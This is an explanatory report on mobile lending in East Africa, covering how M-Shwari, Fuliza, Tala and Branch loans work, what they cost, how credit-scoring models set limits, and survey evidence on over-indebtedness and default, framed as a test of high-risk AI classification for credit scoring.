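# Mobile lending harms in East Africa and what they show about high-risk AI classification

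## What is mobile lending in East Africa, and how does a loan run from application to default?

Mobile lending, or digital credit, offers small, short-term loans that people apply for, receive and repay by phone, with little or no human review. It took off in Kenya in 2012 and spread from there to Tanzania and Uganda. Nearly eight in ten loans in Kenya are now issued through digital channels, according to Central Bank figures reported in *KCB rides on data to disburse digital loans worth Sh1.5 billion daily* (Amadala, 2026).

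The loans run on mobile money, a service that lets a phone company's customers keep money in an account tied to their phone number, send it through a phone menu and withdraw cash from local agents. Kenya's version is M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. It has more than 34 million users, according to Business Today's *M-Pesa Charges 2026, Withdrawal and Send Money Fees*.

In 2006, a Kenyan who wanted a consumer loan had to travel about nine kilometres to the nearest bank branch, see a loan officer and hand in papers, according to *Digital Credit in Kenya*, a study by Gubbins and Totolo for the research organisation FSD Kenya. Ten years later, the average wait for a loan of any type was still 11 days. The bank also had to pay staff to judge each applicant, which made a loan of a few dollars hardly worth making. Digital lenders replaced the officer's judgement with automatic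 rules applied to whatever data they can get about the applicant.

### The lenders

Banks and phone companies were the first to offer mobile loans, and this report calls their products bank-telecom loans. In November 2012, Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, a savings account with a loan attached. The bank, now part of the NCBA group, was then a niche bank for corporate clients. The first loans ran from KSh 100 to KSh 20,000 for 30 days at a fee of 7.5%, according to AFI (2012), a network of financial regulators. The bank had 13,000 open loan accounts the year before the launch. Gubbins and Totolo found that it opened an average of 27,400 a day between 2013 and 2015. Kenya Commercial Bank (KCB) launched a similar product in 2015 and went from around 200,000 new loans a year to about 4 million.

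The model then spread to neighbouring countries. M-Pawa, from Vodacom and the same Commercial Bank of Africa, opened in Tanzania in 2014, and NCBA lends in Uganda through MoKash. In all of these products, a licensed bank makes the loan, while the phone company provides the customers, their data and the means of payment.

Fuliza, also from Safaricom and its partner banks, is an overdraft. When a customer tries to pay by M-Pesa without enough money in the account, Fuliza covers the gap. It is by far the largest product of its kind. Safaricom reported 17.7 million Fuliza customers and KSh 1.47 trillion paid out in the year to March 2026 (Capital Business, *Fuliza loans jump 49pc to Sh1.47tn*, 2026). The average overdraft was about KSh 218, less than two US dollars. If the total and the average are both right, customers used Fuliza about 6.7 billion times that year, or roughly once per customer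 per day.

App lenders are companies without a banking licence that lend through a smartphone app. Tala started in Kenya in March 2014, under the name M-Kopo Rahisi, and Branch in April 2015; OKash and many others came later. They have no phone company as a partner, so they use data from the handset itself. Gubbins and Totolo list call logs, location, social network data and contact lists, which the apps collected with the user's permission. They also cite press figures of 5.6 million loans for Tala and 1.5 million for Branch, averaging about KSh 5,000 and KSh 2,400 respectively. Only press figures were available, because the Central Bank of Kenya did not yet license these companies and they did not publish how many of their loans went bad.

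### One loan in five stages

Either kind of loan goes through an offer, scoring and a limit, payout, and collection, followed by a report to a credit bureau if the borrower does not pay. For example, a Kenyan might want to borrow KSh 1,000, a little under eight dollars, from M-Shwari.

Borrowers can apply for an M-Shwari loan through the M-Pesa menu already on their phones. They pick "Loans and Savings", then M-Shwari, then a loan, and enter an amount and a PIN. None of the steps Safaricom lists involves income or other debts. App lenders have to attract customers first, so they promote their loans more heavily. On *Borrow and grow with confidence*, its page for new customers, Tala asks for a short application and a national ID, and says most borrowers double their limit in two months.

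Borrowers have a loan limit before they apply. To get one, a customer must have used M-Pesa actively for six months. An algorithm sets the first limit from past use of Safaricom's services, which the mobile operators' trade body GSMA lists as M-Pesa, airtime, data and loyalty points. Later limits depend on how regularly the customer saves with M-Shwari and how well he or she has repaid. Under the terms in NCBA's *M-Shwari Key Facts Document* (2019), the bank reviews each limit every 90 days, and limits run from KSh 100 to KSh 50,000. To take KSh 1,000, our borrower needs a limit at least that high. The limit measures past behaviour on the phone, which may not match what the person can afford to repay next month.

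Payout takes seconds, according to CGAP, a financial inclusion research body based at the World Bank. The money goes into the borrower's M-Pesa account, and Tala pays out the same way.

Collection begins on the due date, 30 days later. NCBA's terms set out what follows if our borrower does not pay:

- On day 31 the bank charges a second fee of 7.5% on the unpaid principal.
- Also after day 30, it locks the borrower's M-Shwari savings up to the amount of the debt.
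- On day 61 it takes the money from those savings.
- All the while it cuts the borrower's loan limit, and in the end cancels it.

Once a Fuliza overdraft is more than 30 days old, Safaricom can recover it from the customer's M-Shwari, KCB or NCBA accounts, according to Techweez's *These are Safaricom Fuliza charges for 2022* (2022).

An app lender holds no savings that it could seize when a borrower defaults. Tala sends reminders, adds a late charge and refuses a new loan until the customer has repaid the old one, but a borrower who does not want another loan can ignore all three. This weak leverage is probably a large part of why some app lenders began using borrowers' phone contacts to collect debts.

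The last stage is the report to a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and sells them to lenders. If the M-Shwari loan is still unpaid after 120 days, the bank lists the borrower as a defaulter, with 30 days' notice beforehand. Other lenders in Kenya can then see the record. A default on KSh 1,000 is, in this respect, the same kind of event as a default on a car loan. (The 120 days are M-Shwari's own threshold. Other lenders and researchers count default from other dates, so default rates from different sources rarely compare directly.)

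### What the loan costs

A 7.5% fee on a 30-day loan is equivalent to a simple annual rate of 7.5% × 365 ÷ 30, or about 91%. Critics made this calculation early on. In Fortune's *Are Kenya's mobile banking services unfair* (2014), Fuchs, a former overseer of World Bank financial reforms in Kenya, called the price "extremely high" and expected such loans to do little to transform poor households, though he acknowledged that they could bring relief to people short of cash.

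M-Shwari's fee has not changed since 2012. According to NCBA's *Change of Excise Duty Collection Process* (2024), Kenya has charged 20% excise duty on the fee since the 2021/22 financial year, which adds 1.5% of the loan to the cost. Safaricom's *M-Shwari* page listed the total charge as 9% in March 2025. Safaricom deducts the duty from the loan before sending it, so our borrower of KSh 1,000 receives KSh 985 and owes KSh 1,075, a cost of about 111% a year on the cash received.

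Tala instead charges a daily rate, which starts at 0.3%. The borrower can keep the money for up to 61 days, after which Tala adds a single late charge of 8% of the balance, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Tala stopped adding excise duty on 27 December 2024, after a change in tax law. The table compares the cost in shillings of a KSh 1,000 loan from M-Shwari, including duty, with one from Tala at its lowest rate.

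| Borrower repays on | M-Shwari | Tala |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Day 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Day 31 | 180 | 93 |
| Day 60 | 180 | 180 |

M-Shwari and Tala loans cost the same at 30 and 60 days. They differ before and between those dates because M-Shwari's flat fee is not reduced for early repayment and doubles if the borrower is a day late. The Tala column shows a best case. Tala lowers its daily rate as customers repay on time, so a new customer may well pay more. Its worked example shows KSh 150 of interest on KSh 1,000 without giving the term, which would be 50 days at 0.3% a day or 30 days at 0.5%.

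Before tax, an average Fuliza overdraft of KSh 218 costs about KSh 2 if the customer repays it within three days and about KSh 70 if it runs for 30 days. These figures include the 1% access fee and use the tariff in HapaKenya's *Safaricom to reduce Fuliza daily charges from October 1* (2022).

For a single 30-day loan, KSh 90 may be a good price for keeping a shop stocked. But the yearly rate matters for people who borrow again as soon as they have repaid, and there seem to be many of them. In the surveys behind CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution*, more than half of digital borrowers in both Kenya and Tanzania had a loan outstanding when interviewed.

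### The size of the market, and why the evidence is mostly Kenyan

The Central Bank of Kenya now publishes totals for the non-bank digital lenders it licenses. Their outstanding loans were KSh 153.8 billion (about US$1.18 billion) in June 2026, double the figure of a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of that growth probably comes from newly licensed companies that were already lending, since their loans enter the total only once they have a licence. The number of licensed lenders rose from 126 in July 2025 to 281 by October 2026. The Central Bank attributed the growth in 2025 mainly to the larger number of licensed lenders.

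Reports disagree on whether the average digital loan grew in 2025. Business Daily, using Central Bank data, put it at KSh 16,341 in December 2025, up 17.4% from KSh 13,917 a year earlier. Capital FM's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026), which covers the Central Bank's annual report, described the average as "broadly unchanged". The higher growth figure looks right, because the annual report gives KSh 110.1 billion outstanding on 6.74 million active accounts, or about KSh 16,300 each, and the same calculation for 2024 gives roughly KSh 14,000. This "average loan" is therefore an average balance. It also includes the education, business and asset loans that licensed lenders offer, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical app loan. Sacco Review's *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025* reported that most loans from these lenders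 were below KSh 20,000.

Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) gives the latest count, 9.6 million loans worth KSh 165.1 billion as of August 2026. These are almost certainly the loans still open, because their total value is so close to the June balance, although the Central Bank's description of them as loans lenders have "granted" sounds like a running total since licensing began in 2022.

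These figures exclude M-Shwari, Fuliza and KCB's mobile loans, which banks hold. Banks report how much they lend over a period, and because the same money may be lent and repaid many times in a year, those totals cannot be added to the balances above. KCB alone lends an average of KSh 1.5 billion a day by phone.

Borrowers from licensed lenders say they use the loans for personal expenses, business, farming and emergencies, and Business Daily reports more borrowing for food and school fees. In the older CGAP surveys, household needs were the most common use and business the second, with airtime third in Tanzania. Fewer than one borrower in ten had used a loan for medical needs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that digital credit cushions people against shocks.

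Most of the evidence in this report comes from Kenya, partly because most of the lending happens there. In 2025 NCBA paid out KSh 1.35 trillion in digital loans in Kenya, nearly 70 times the KSh 20 billion it paid out in Uganda, according to TechTrendsKE's *NCBA Leans on Digital Loans as Mobile Credit Scales Across Its Business* (2026). Digital lending also started earlier in Kenya, and researchers have studied it more closely there. CGAP and its partners interviewed more than 3,000 Kenyans and 4,500 Tanzanians, and found that over a third of phone owners in Kenya had used digital credit, compared with a fifth in Tanzania. They ran no such survey in Uganda. The Kenyan sample represents only the 77% of adults who owned a phone, and in several remote counties interviewers failed to reach almost half the people selected. Findings about Kenya are therefore a reasonable guide to how these products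 work elsewhere in the region, but a weaker guide to how many people they have hurt.

Some AI laws, most notably the EU's AI Act, now classify credit scoring as high-risk, the strictest tier short of a ban. Phone lending in East Africa is more than a decade old, so its record can be used to check whether such a tier would have covered the harms borrowers suffered.

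## How do lenders' models decide who gets a loan and how much?

A digital lender never meets its applicants, so it relies on a credit-scoring model, a statistical model that uses data about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will default. The lender refuses people whose risk is above a cut-off and gives the others a loan limit, which rises if they repay. The lender then uses the results of those loans to build the next version of the model.

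Lenders rarely describe their scoring in public. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) gives the closest look at it in Kenya. Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi between February and November 2025, followed four start-ups that build scoring systems and interviewed 30 people, most of them data scientists or people in finance. The paper uses false names for the start-ups and interviewees, so its findings show how the trade works but not how Tala or Branch in particular scores borrowers.

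### What goes into a score

Bank-telecom lenders start with the phone company's records, but sources disagree about which records M-Shwari's first model used. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe a scorecard built from call records and airtime purchases, while Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, call it a simple rule based on mobile money use. Both accounts may be incomplete, since the bank has never published the formula.

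Other lenders have no access to Safaricom's records, but they can rebuild much of them from text messages. M-Pesa texts its customers after every transaction, and banks send similar alerts. An app with permission to read texts can use these messages to reconstruct the customer's M-Pesa statement. Several of the start-ups regarded this as the best data available. A product lead at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa that banks now use this method too, through apps built by outside companies, and admitted that the result is not fully accurate.

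People have to label text messages to train the software that sorts them. One of Mwesigwa's interviewees had a contract to label 50,000 texts for a Silicon Valley start-up entering Kenya. The client asked him to mark names, times, amounts and utility payments, and he suggested adding food and sports betting. Once trained, the software can show a lender what a person earns, spends and already owes. The head of one data company said her company could produce such a profile in 20 minutes, including whether the customer gambles and where they eat.

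Lenders' models also use data from the borrower's phone. For *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed 25 managers, data scientists and investors at companies that build or run phone-based lending in poorer countries. One of them, whose firm sells scoring models worldwide, said that customers with more than 12 finance apps are over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. That makes sense if the apps belong to other lenders. He also said that people who take unusually many selfies repay worse, and that his firm doesn't really try to explain such patterns.

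Past repayment, where a record of it exists, is the most direct evidence of whether a borrower will repay. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that the bank's final score gives 85% of the weight to the credit bureau's score and 15% to the bank's own.

### From data to a predicted chance of default

A new lender has no old loans to learn from. It usually begins with what the industry calls an expert scorecard, a list in which experienced credit officers award points for particular traits and habits. A consultant who had worked on Kenya's earliest scoring told Mwesigwa it was "guesswork, but expert guesswork". (A scorecard like this may fall outside the legal definition of AI even though it does the same job as a trained model.)

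After the first loans fall due, the lender can train a model on the data it had about each borrower before the loan and whether they repaid. Data scientists turn the raw data into features, such as last month's income or the amount spent on betting, and test which ones are correlated with repayment. They could create hundreds of features, but the data scientists Mwesigwa met usually kept fewer than 20.

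The large banks' method is quite old-fashioned. A data scientist at one of them uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results into a sum *s*, and converts that sum into a probability of default:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

If an applicant's weighted features add up to −2, the predicted chance of default is about 12%. One more warning sign that raises the sum to −1 would raise that chance to about 27%. Training finds the weights that best fit the old loans.

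Sensible guesses about who will repay can be badly wrong. A start-up that Mwesigwa calls Moonshot based its first model on how much money had passed through a person's account in six months and how much the flow varied. It expected people with high cash flow to repay a KSh 500 loan easily, but only about one in five borrowers did. According to its data scientist, people with a lot of money coming in did not care about small penalties, often had loans from five or six lenders, and chose whom to pay first. A score therefore predicts whether a person will repay a particular lender, which depends on the person's means, which other lenders they owe, and what happens if they don't pay.

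Lenders score new borrowers with application models, and existing customers, whose repayment record they already have, with behavioural models. Kenyan data scientists judge both by the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers. The Gini is twice the AUC ("area under the curve"), minus one. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At one large bank, a decent application model has a Gini of at least 0.3 (an AUC of at least 0.65), and a good behavioural model reaches 0.6 (an AUC of 0.8).

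A scorecard can rank applicants well and still produce many defaults, because the default rate also depends on how risky the applicants are as a group and how many of them the lender accepts. One bank's product lead complained that scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 had produced default rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that the true Gini must have been much lower. They may be right, but this does not follow from the default rates alone.

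### How well phone data predict repayment

The study by Björkegren and Grissen is useful because its lender offered credit to people with good, bad and no credit records. The lender, a phone company in a middle-income South American country, wanted to move prepaid customers to monthly billing, which gave each of them about $30 of credit. It invited customers whose phone use was high enough, and 7,068 accepted. Of these, 11% fell more than 15 days behind on a bill, which the company counted as default.

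The researchers had records of the time, length and location of each person's calls and texts before the switch, typically for 16 weeks. They did not have the content, mobile money records or top-ups. From these records they computed about 5,500 features that might relate to repayment. For example, a monthly rhythm in phone use could indicate a salary, and erratic use could indicate trouble managing money. They used the number of a person's contacts but not who those contacts were, because they did not want someone's access to credit to depend on their acquaintances. They trained models on four-fifths of the customers, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every customer had been in a test group.

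Their standard phone models reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77, against 0.51 to 0.57 for models using credit bureau data. Part of that lead came from timing. Customers who switched in the same week had similar phone patterns and faced the same events, so a model could score well by recognising the week. When the researchers compared customers only within the same week, the phone models' AUC fell to about 0.62. When they trained the models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the phone models scored between 0.59 and 0.64, still ahead of the bureau models. The second test matters most because a real lender always has to predict later customers from earlier ones. Its results are equivalent to a Gini of about 0.2 to 0.3, at or below what the Kenyan bank calls decent.

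Even a modestly accurate ranking of borrowers is worth money to a lender. Among customers with a bureau record, 12% defaulted. If the company had accepted only the safer half of them, the default rate would have been 9.7% using bureau scores or 8.3% using phone scores. Among customers with no bureau record who met the same phone-score standard, 6.6% defaulted. This supports the industry's main claim, that lenders can use phone data to find reliable borrowers whom banks can't identify.

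These results may not carry over fully to Kenyan cash loans. A customer who ignores a phone bill loses the service, a stronger reason to pay than most app lenders can offer. But Kenyan lenders can use M-Pesa records, which the study lacked and which should improve prediction.

### Why lenders accept losses on first loans

A lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If it refuses everyone who rarely uses M-Pesa, it will never learn which of them would have repaid, and its next model will repeat the old rule. Björkegren and Grissen call this the problem of missing labels. The South American company got round it by lending permissively at first. Several of the lenders Smith interviewed went further and gave out small loans largely at random to see who repaid.

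The resulting losses are heavy. A product lead at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa that lending to the mass market on an application scorecard leads to default rates of 20% to 30%, and that a better scorecard might bring this down to 10% or 15%. CGAP's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit* describes older Tanzanian records in which nearly 40% of first loans under TSh 10,000 (about $5) ended in default, compared with under 25% of larger ones. CGAP linked this to weak screening and criticised lenders that cover the risk with high prices instead of assessing first-time borrowers properly. These lenders use the first loan to find out whether a borrower will repay, and the high price covers the defaults.

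Customers who repay cover the losses from those who default. The product lead said that those who pay the first time tend to keep paying, and that the good customers have to "take care of the bad customers". Suppose a lender gives ten new customers KSh 500 each at a 15% fee, spends KSh 20 on handling each loan, and three of them default. It collects KSh 525 in fees, loses KSh 1,500 of principal and spends KSh 200 on handling, for a net loss of KSh 1,175. The other seven then borrow KSh 1,000 at a time, also at 15%, and an assumed 5% of them default in each round. These later loans earn an average of KSh 72.50 each, so the lender recovers its initial loss during the third round of them.

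Loan limits start low and then climb because a small first loan reduces what the lender can lose while finding out whether a new customer will repay, and the profit comes from larger loans to people who return. Moonshot's data scientist described a sliding scale rather than a simple decision to approve or reject. Two customers may both look able to repay KSh 20,000, but if something in one customer's record suggests he might choose not to, he starts with a smaller limit and works his way up.

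A low limit also gives the borrower some protection, because it caps what he can owe to one lender, but it doesn't limit what he owes to others. A rising limit shows that he has repaid, but he may have done so from earnings or by borrowing elsewhere, and a lender can't tell which unless it can see his other debts. Some lenders check for other debts. The bank that relies mainly on bureau scores also estimates what the customer can afford, and will lend about KSh 1,000 to someone who could manage KSh 1,500. It is unknown how many lenders do this.

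### Gaming and secrecy

Borrowers have worked out some of the lenders' rules. At the same bank, customers noticed that moving more money through their accounts raised their limits, so the bank capped how much account activity alone could raise a score. Moonshot treats it as a warning sign when one phone sends 20 loan applications in ten days under four phone numbers. Lenders often keep their rules secret to stop borrowers from gaming them, but this also keeps borrowers from learning why a lender refused them.

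*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to measure the downside of disclosing how a model makes decisions. The researchers built an app that collected phone data as loan apps do. Financial regulations prevented them from lending, so the app paid rewards based on how people used their phones.

Their model of gaming is simple. A person who normally sends *x₀* texts a week gains *β* shillings for each extra text the rule counts, and the nuisance of changing habits grows with the square of the change, at a rate *c*. The person does best by sending

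x = x₀ + β ÷ c

texts. A habit that is cheap to change (a low *c*) moves a lot as soon as someone puts a reward on it, and then it no longer says much about the person. An ordinary model ignores this. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method chooses weights that will still predict well after people have responded to them, which usually means relying less on habits that are easy to fake.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), as the paper is now called, estimated *c*, which measures how hard each habit is to change, by paying people to change one habit at a time. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by about 0.5. The online appendix lists estimates for 64 habits. Making calls was about 14 times as hard to change as sending texts, and receiving calls was harder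 still, because other people have to cooperate.

In the last stage, the app offered users up to KSh 1,000 if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the exact formula and sliders for trying out different behaviour, and others saw neither. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that disclosing the formula worsened the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the manipulation-robust rules by 9.3%. Payouts were about the size of a typical digital loan at the time, so participants had a realistic incentive to game the rules. However, the rules were much simpler than a commercial model, and people had a week to respond to them, whereas real borrowers have years. The experiment suggests that a lender could publish its rule with a moderate loss of accuracy, provided it designed the rule to be published.

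In the same experiment, before anyone had a reason to cheat, Björkegren and colleagues tried to predict income from twelve measures of calls and texts. Their model explained about 2% of the variation between people. Call and text habits may help predict repayment, but this result suggests they are almost no help in predicting income. Lenders that read M-Pesa messages know far more about what a person earns.

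### What is known about named lenders

Public sources on M-Shwari, Tala and Branch describe the kinds of data that go into a score, but not the weights, the cut-offs, the accuracy or the default rates that these lenders accept on first loans. Accounts from people in the industry strongly support the claim that lenders in general lose money on new borrowers, but it is an inference that M-Shwari or Tala does so deliberately, and the scale is also inferred.

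The Hustler Fund, a digital loan scheme that Kenya's government launched in November 2022, is a partial exception. An engineering manager at one of the phone companies told Mwesigwa that existing models were shutting out most of the population, so the Fund's designers set aside signals such as betting and account turnover. He put its repayment rate well below 40%, against about 60% for mobile loans generally. His 60% implies about 40% default, above the 20% to 30% that the bank's product lead gave, but they were probably measuring different things. The effect of the scoring on the Fund's losses cannot be separated out, because the Fund also lent to people whom others had refused, removed a penalty for not paying by not reporting defaulters to credit bureaus and, according to the same manager, began as a political promise.

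### Who gets less

Smith's interviewees at lending companies said that women repay better than men, yet men get more of the loans in most countries, and larger ones. Women made up about 35% of borrowers at one lender in Kenya, 20% to 30% in India, and close to half in Mexico and the Philippines. This pattern casts doubt on a claim lenders often make, that their models cannot discriminate because they don't use gender. Smith found this belief across the companies she interviewed.

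There are several possible causes. Fewer women may apply, since in Kenya women are 34% less likely than men to use the internet on a phone, and the better handset in a household often belongs to the man. A model can also pick up gender indirectly, through features such as income or steady employment. Smith raises a third possibility, based on two large lenders who said that a key part of their assessment is a customer's lifetime value, meaning the revenue they expect over the whole relationship minus the cost of winning and serving the customer. Someone who borrows larger sums and sometimes pays late can be worth more on this measure than someone who borrows little and always pays on time. If men are more likely to borrow large sums and pay late, as her interviewees reported, a model designed for profit will favour them even though women are the safer risk.

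The evidence for this is thin. The shares are rough figures from interviews with managers, who provided no data, and nobody compared approval rates for male and female applicants with similar records. In the South American study, women repaid slightly less often than men, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Björkegren and Grissen also found that their model predicted about equally well for men and women, and for people inside and outside the capital, though with wide margins of error. However, a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still approve far fewer people in one of them.

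No comparable test of a Kenyan lender by region has come to light, but one practice probably works against rural and poorer borrowers. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier and checks whether other people have used it to borrow, which helps catch fraud. But Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common in the countryside and among the urban poor, whom these companies say they want to include. Operators also resell numbers that have gone unused, so a new owner can inherit the previous owner's bad record.

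Lenders could check for such gaps fairly easily. Kenyan apps verify customers' identities at sign-up, which gives lenders access to their gender and age. A lender can therefore leave gender out of its model and still use it to audit the results.

### The lender's arithmetic

All of this feeds into one decision, where to put the cut-off. Take a KSh 1,000 loan with a 15% fee, and suppose that the lender spends KSh 20 on each loan and gets nothing back from defaulters. If *p* is the chance of default, the average profit is

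(1 − p) × 150 − p × 1,000 − 20

The lender breaks even when p is 130 ÷ 1,150, or about 11.3%, and makes money on anyone below that level. If it recovers 30% of the principal from defaulters, the loss on each falls from KSh 1,000 to KSh 700, and the break-even point rises to 130 ÷ 850, or about 15.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other fees.

| Fee on KSh 1,000 | Break-even default rate, nothing recovered | Break-even default rate, 30% of principal recovered |
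|---|---|---|
| KSh 75 | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| KSh 150 | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| KSh 300 | 21.5% | 28.0% |

These calculations leave out tax, the lender's own borrowing costs and what it pays collectors. Even so, they show that a lender charging a 7.5% fee can absorb few defaults, which may be part of the reason M-Shwari takes unpaid debts out of customers' savings. If 30% of borrowers default, first loans lose money even when the lender charges a 30% fee and recovers some of the unpaid debt, so it depends on repeat business.

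Suppose the model is perfectly accurate. It gives 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default each, and exactly 100 of them default. The lender collects KSh 135,000 in fees, loses KSh 100,000 and spends KSh 20,000, for a profit of KSh 15,000. By the lender's standards nothing has gone wrong, because it knew how many people would default and priced the loans to cover them. In the training data, people who repaid by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere also count as successes. Preventing this kind of harm would require a different prediction target, such as whether the borrower can repay without hardship, rather than better prediction of default. The lender would have to collect data on that and be willing to turn down profitable customers.

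Collection affects who gets a loan. With 30% of principal recovered, the profit on those 1,000 loans triples to KSh 45,000. The lender can also start lending to a group in which 14% default, which would lose KSh 31,000 per 1,000 loans without recovery but earns KSh 11,000 with it. Recovery can help borrowers, because a lender that collects fairly can lend to people it would otherwise refuse, or charge everyone less. But 30% of KSh 1,000 is only KSh 300, so the lender gains only if collection costs less than that per defaulter. Lawyers and home visits are too expensive for such small sums, while sending threatening messages to a borrower's phone contacts costs almost nothing.

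Pressure to repay probably also affects the model. If threats make more people pay on time, the lender records them as good borrowers, and its next model will approve more applicants like them. No source documents this for a named lender, but it follows from training on past repayment, since the records don't show why people paid.

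## Did mobile loans leave borrowers over-indebted?

Borrowers are over-indebted if they cannot repay their debts, or can repay them only by cutting essentials, borrowing again or selling assets. By that definition, mobile loans have left a large minority of East African borrowers over-indebted at some point. Lenders' records miss part of this because they show whether a loan was repaid, but not what the borrower gave up to repay it. It is much less clear that the loans made borrowers worse off on average. A few studies can separate the effect of a loan from the circumstances that led someone to take it, and they found small gains or no effect. Two of the three main studies come from outside East Africa.

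### What borrowers reported

The most complete evidence comes from phone surveys that CGAP and its partners ran in Kenya and Tanzania. Each survey covered about 1,100 people who had used digital credit. The table shows the share who said they had ever had each kind of trouble.

| Digital borrowers who had ever | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid late | about half | about half |
| Defaulted | 12.5% | 31% |
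| Cut food purchases to repay | 20% | 9% |
| Borrowed more to repay | 16% | 4% |

In Kenyan interviews from early 2017, Gubbins and Totolo found that about one borrower in three had borrowed again, cut food purchases, skipped a school fee payment, sold assets or gone without medical treatment to repay. Their sample represents about 19.7 million phone owners, 35% of whom had used a digital loan. That implies roughly 2.3 million people had taken at least one of these steps, including about 1.4 million who had bought less food. The survey counts someone who did so once to clear a loan of a few hundred shillings the same as someone who did so every month, so it can't show how many people were in lasting trouble.

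Default rates miss much of this hardship. Kenyan borrowers defaulted far less often than Tanzanians but cut back on food about twice as often. In Kenya, borrowers who had paid late without defaulting were about 20% more likely than defaulters to have taken one of the five steps, and many of them probably avoided default by doing so. Hardship and default overlapped more in Tanzania. According to CGAP's *Helping or Hurting?*, 37% of the borrowers there who had cut food purchases had also defaulted, and 82% had repaid late. Those who had cut food purchases were also more likely than others to have several loans at once.

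Hardship was most common among people who were already short of money. Gubbins and Totolo sorted borrowers by five signs of vulnerability, such as often running out of money between paydays or going without medicine. About half of the most vulnerable group had taken one of the five steps to repay a loan, compared with a third of the middle group and a seventh of the least vulnerable. However, one of the signs was having sold assets or borrowed to repay a loan in the past year. That is nearly the same as the outcome, so the true gap is probably smaller.

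The surveys probably understate default. Some people are ashamed to admit defaulting, and the Kenyan interviewers failed to reach 31% of the people they tried to call, which would include anyone who had dropped a phone number to escape a lender.

Borrowers in Kenya who had paid late most often blamed poor business (21%), a lost job or other income (19%), bad planning (17%) or more important expenses (16%). Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, which covers a trial among people 90 to 150 days behind on a digital loan, also concludes that many default because of a temporary shock and not as a strategy. By contrast, the start-up Moonshot's better-off customers chose which lenders to pay. Both kinds of default happen, but only the first is a sign of over-indebtedness, and a lender's records don't show which kind occurred.

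### Why default figures disagree

Published default rates for East African digital loans range from 12% to over 80%, mostly because they count different things. CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* covers more than 20 million Tanzanian loans, averaging under $15, made over 23 months. Of these loans, 17% were in default, while 31% of Tanzanian borrowers said they had defaulted. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of loans and the second is a share of borrowers. If ten people each take five loans and two of them default on their last one, 4% of the loans default but 20% of the borrowers do.

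In the same records, 85% of the loans active at the end of the period had gone unpaid for more than 90 days. This figure overstates how often borrowers default, because repaid loans leave the books within weeks and unpaid ones stay. Suppose a lender makes 100 equal one-month loans every month, and 10 of each 100 are never repaid. If it keeps the unpaid loans on its books, after a year it holds the newest 100 loans and 110 old unpaid ones. More than half of its outstanding loans are overdue, even though 90% of the loans it makes are repaid.

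Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* misreads a figure from Kenya's Central Bank, which put the non-performing share of digital loans of KSh 1,000 or less at 83.1% in June 2025. The article takes this to mean that eight in ten such borrowers failed to repay. The ratio covers only loans still on lenders' books, so the share of borrowers who default is almost certainly much lower. It does suggest that lenders hold many tiny unpaid debts.

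The lenders' own association also gives a very high figure for write-offs. According to allAfrica's *One in Six Kenyans Default On Loans, Report*, the association says industry members lent about KSh 180 billion in 2024 and wrote off KSh 54 billion to KSh 72 billion, or 30% to 40% of the money lent. If lenders recovered none of the written-off money, they would have to charge the remaining customers 43% to 67% per loan just to replace the lost principal, far above M-Shwari's 9% or the 15% in Tala's worked example. Either lenders later collect much of what they write off, or the figure is too high. Lenders also have some reason to stress their losses, since they use them to explain their prices.

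The Tanzanian records are more useful for showing which loans go wrong. First-time borrowers and people under 25 defaulted more often than average, even though the younger borrowers took smaller loans. The poorest and most rural regions had the highest rates of late payment and default. People who borrowed early in the morning were the most likely to pay on time, and CGAP suggests that many were traders buying the day's stock. Those who borrowed at one or two in the morning were the most likely to default. CGAP also found many persistently late payers who took another expensive loan from the same lender and fell behind again, which is closer to a debt trap than a single default is.

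### Whether default is rising

The share of Kenyan borrowers who had defaulted rose from 10.7% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2024, according to FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024), which reports results from the national household finance survey. Wangari (2024), in *Loan defaulting on rise, report*, describes these people as "defaulting on loans completely", so the figure excludes those who were merely late. Because it covers all loans, digital or not, it can't be used as a default rate for mobile lending.

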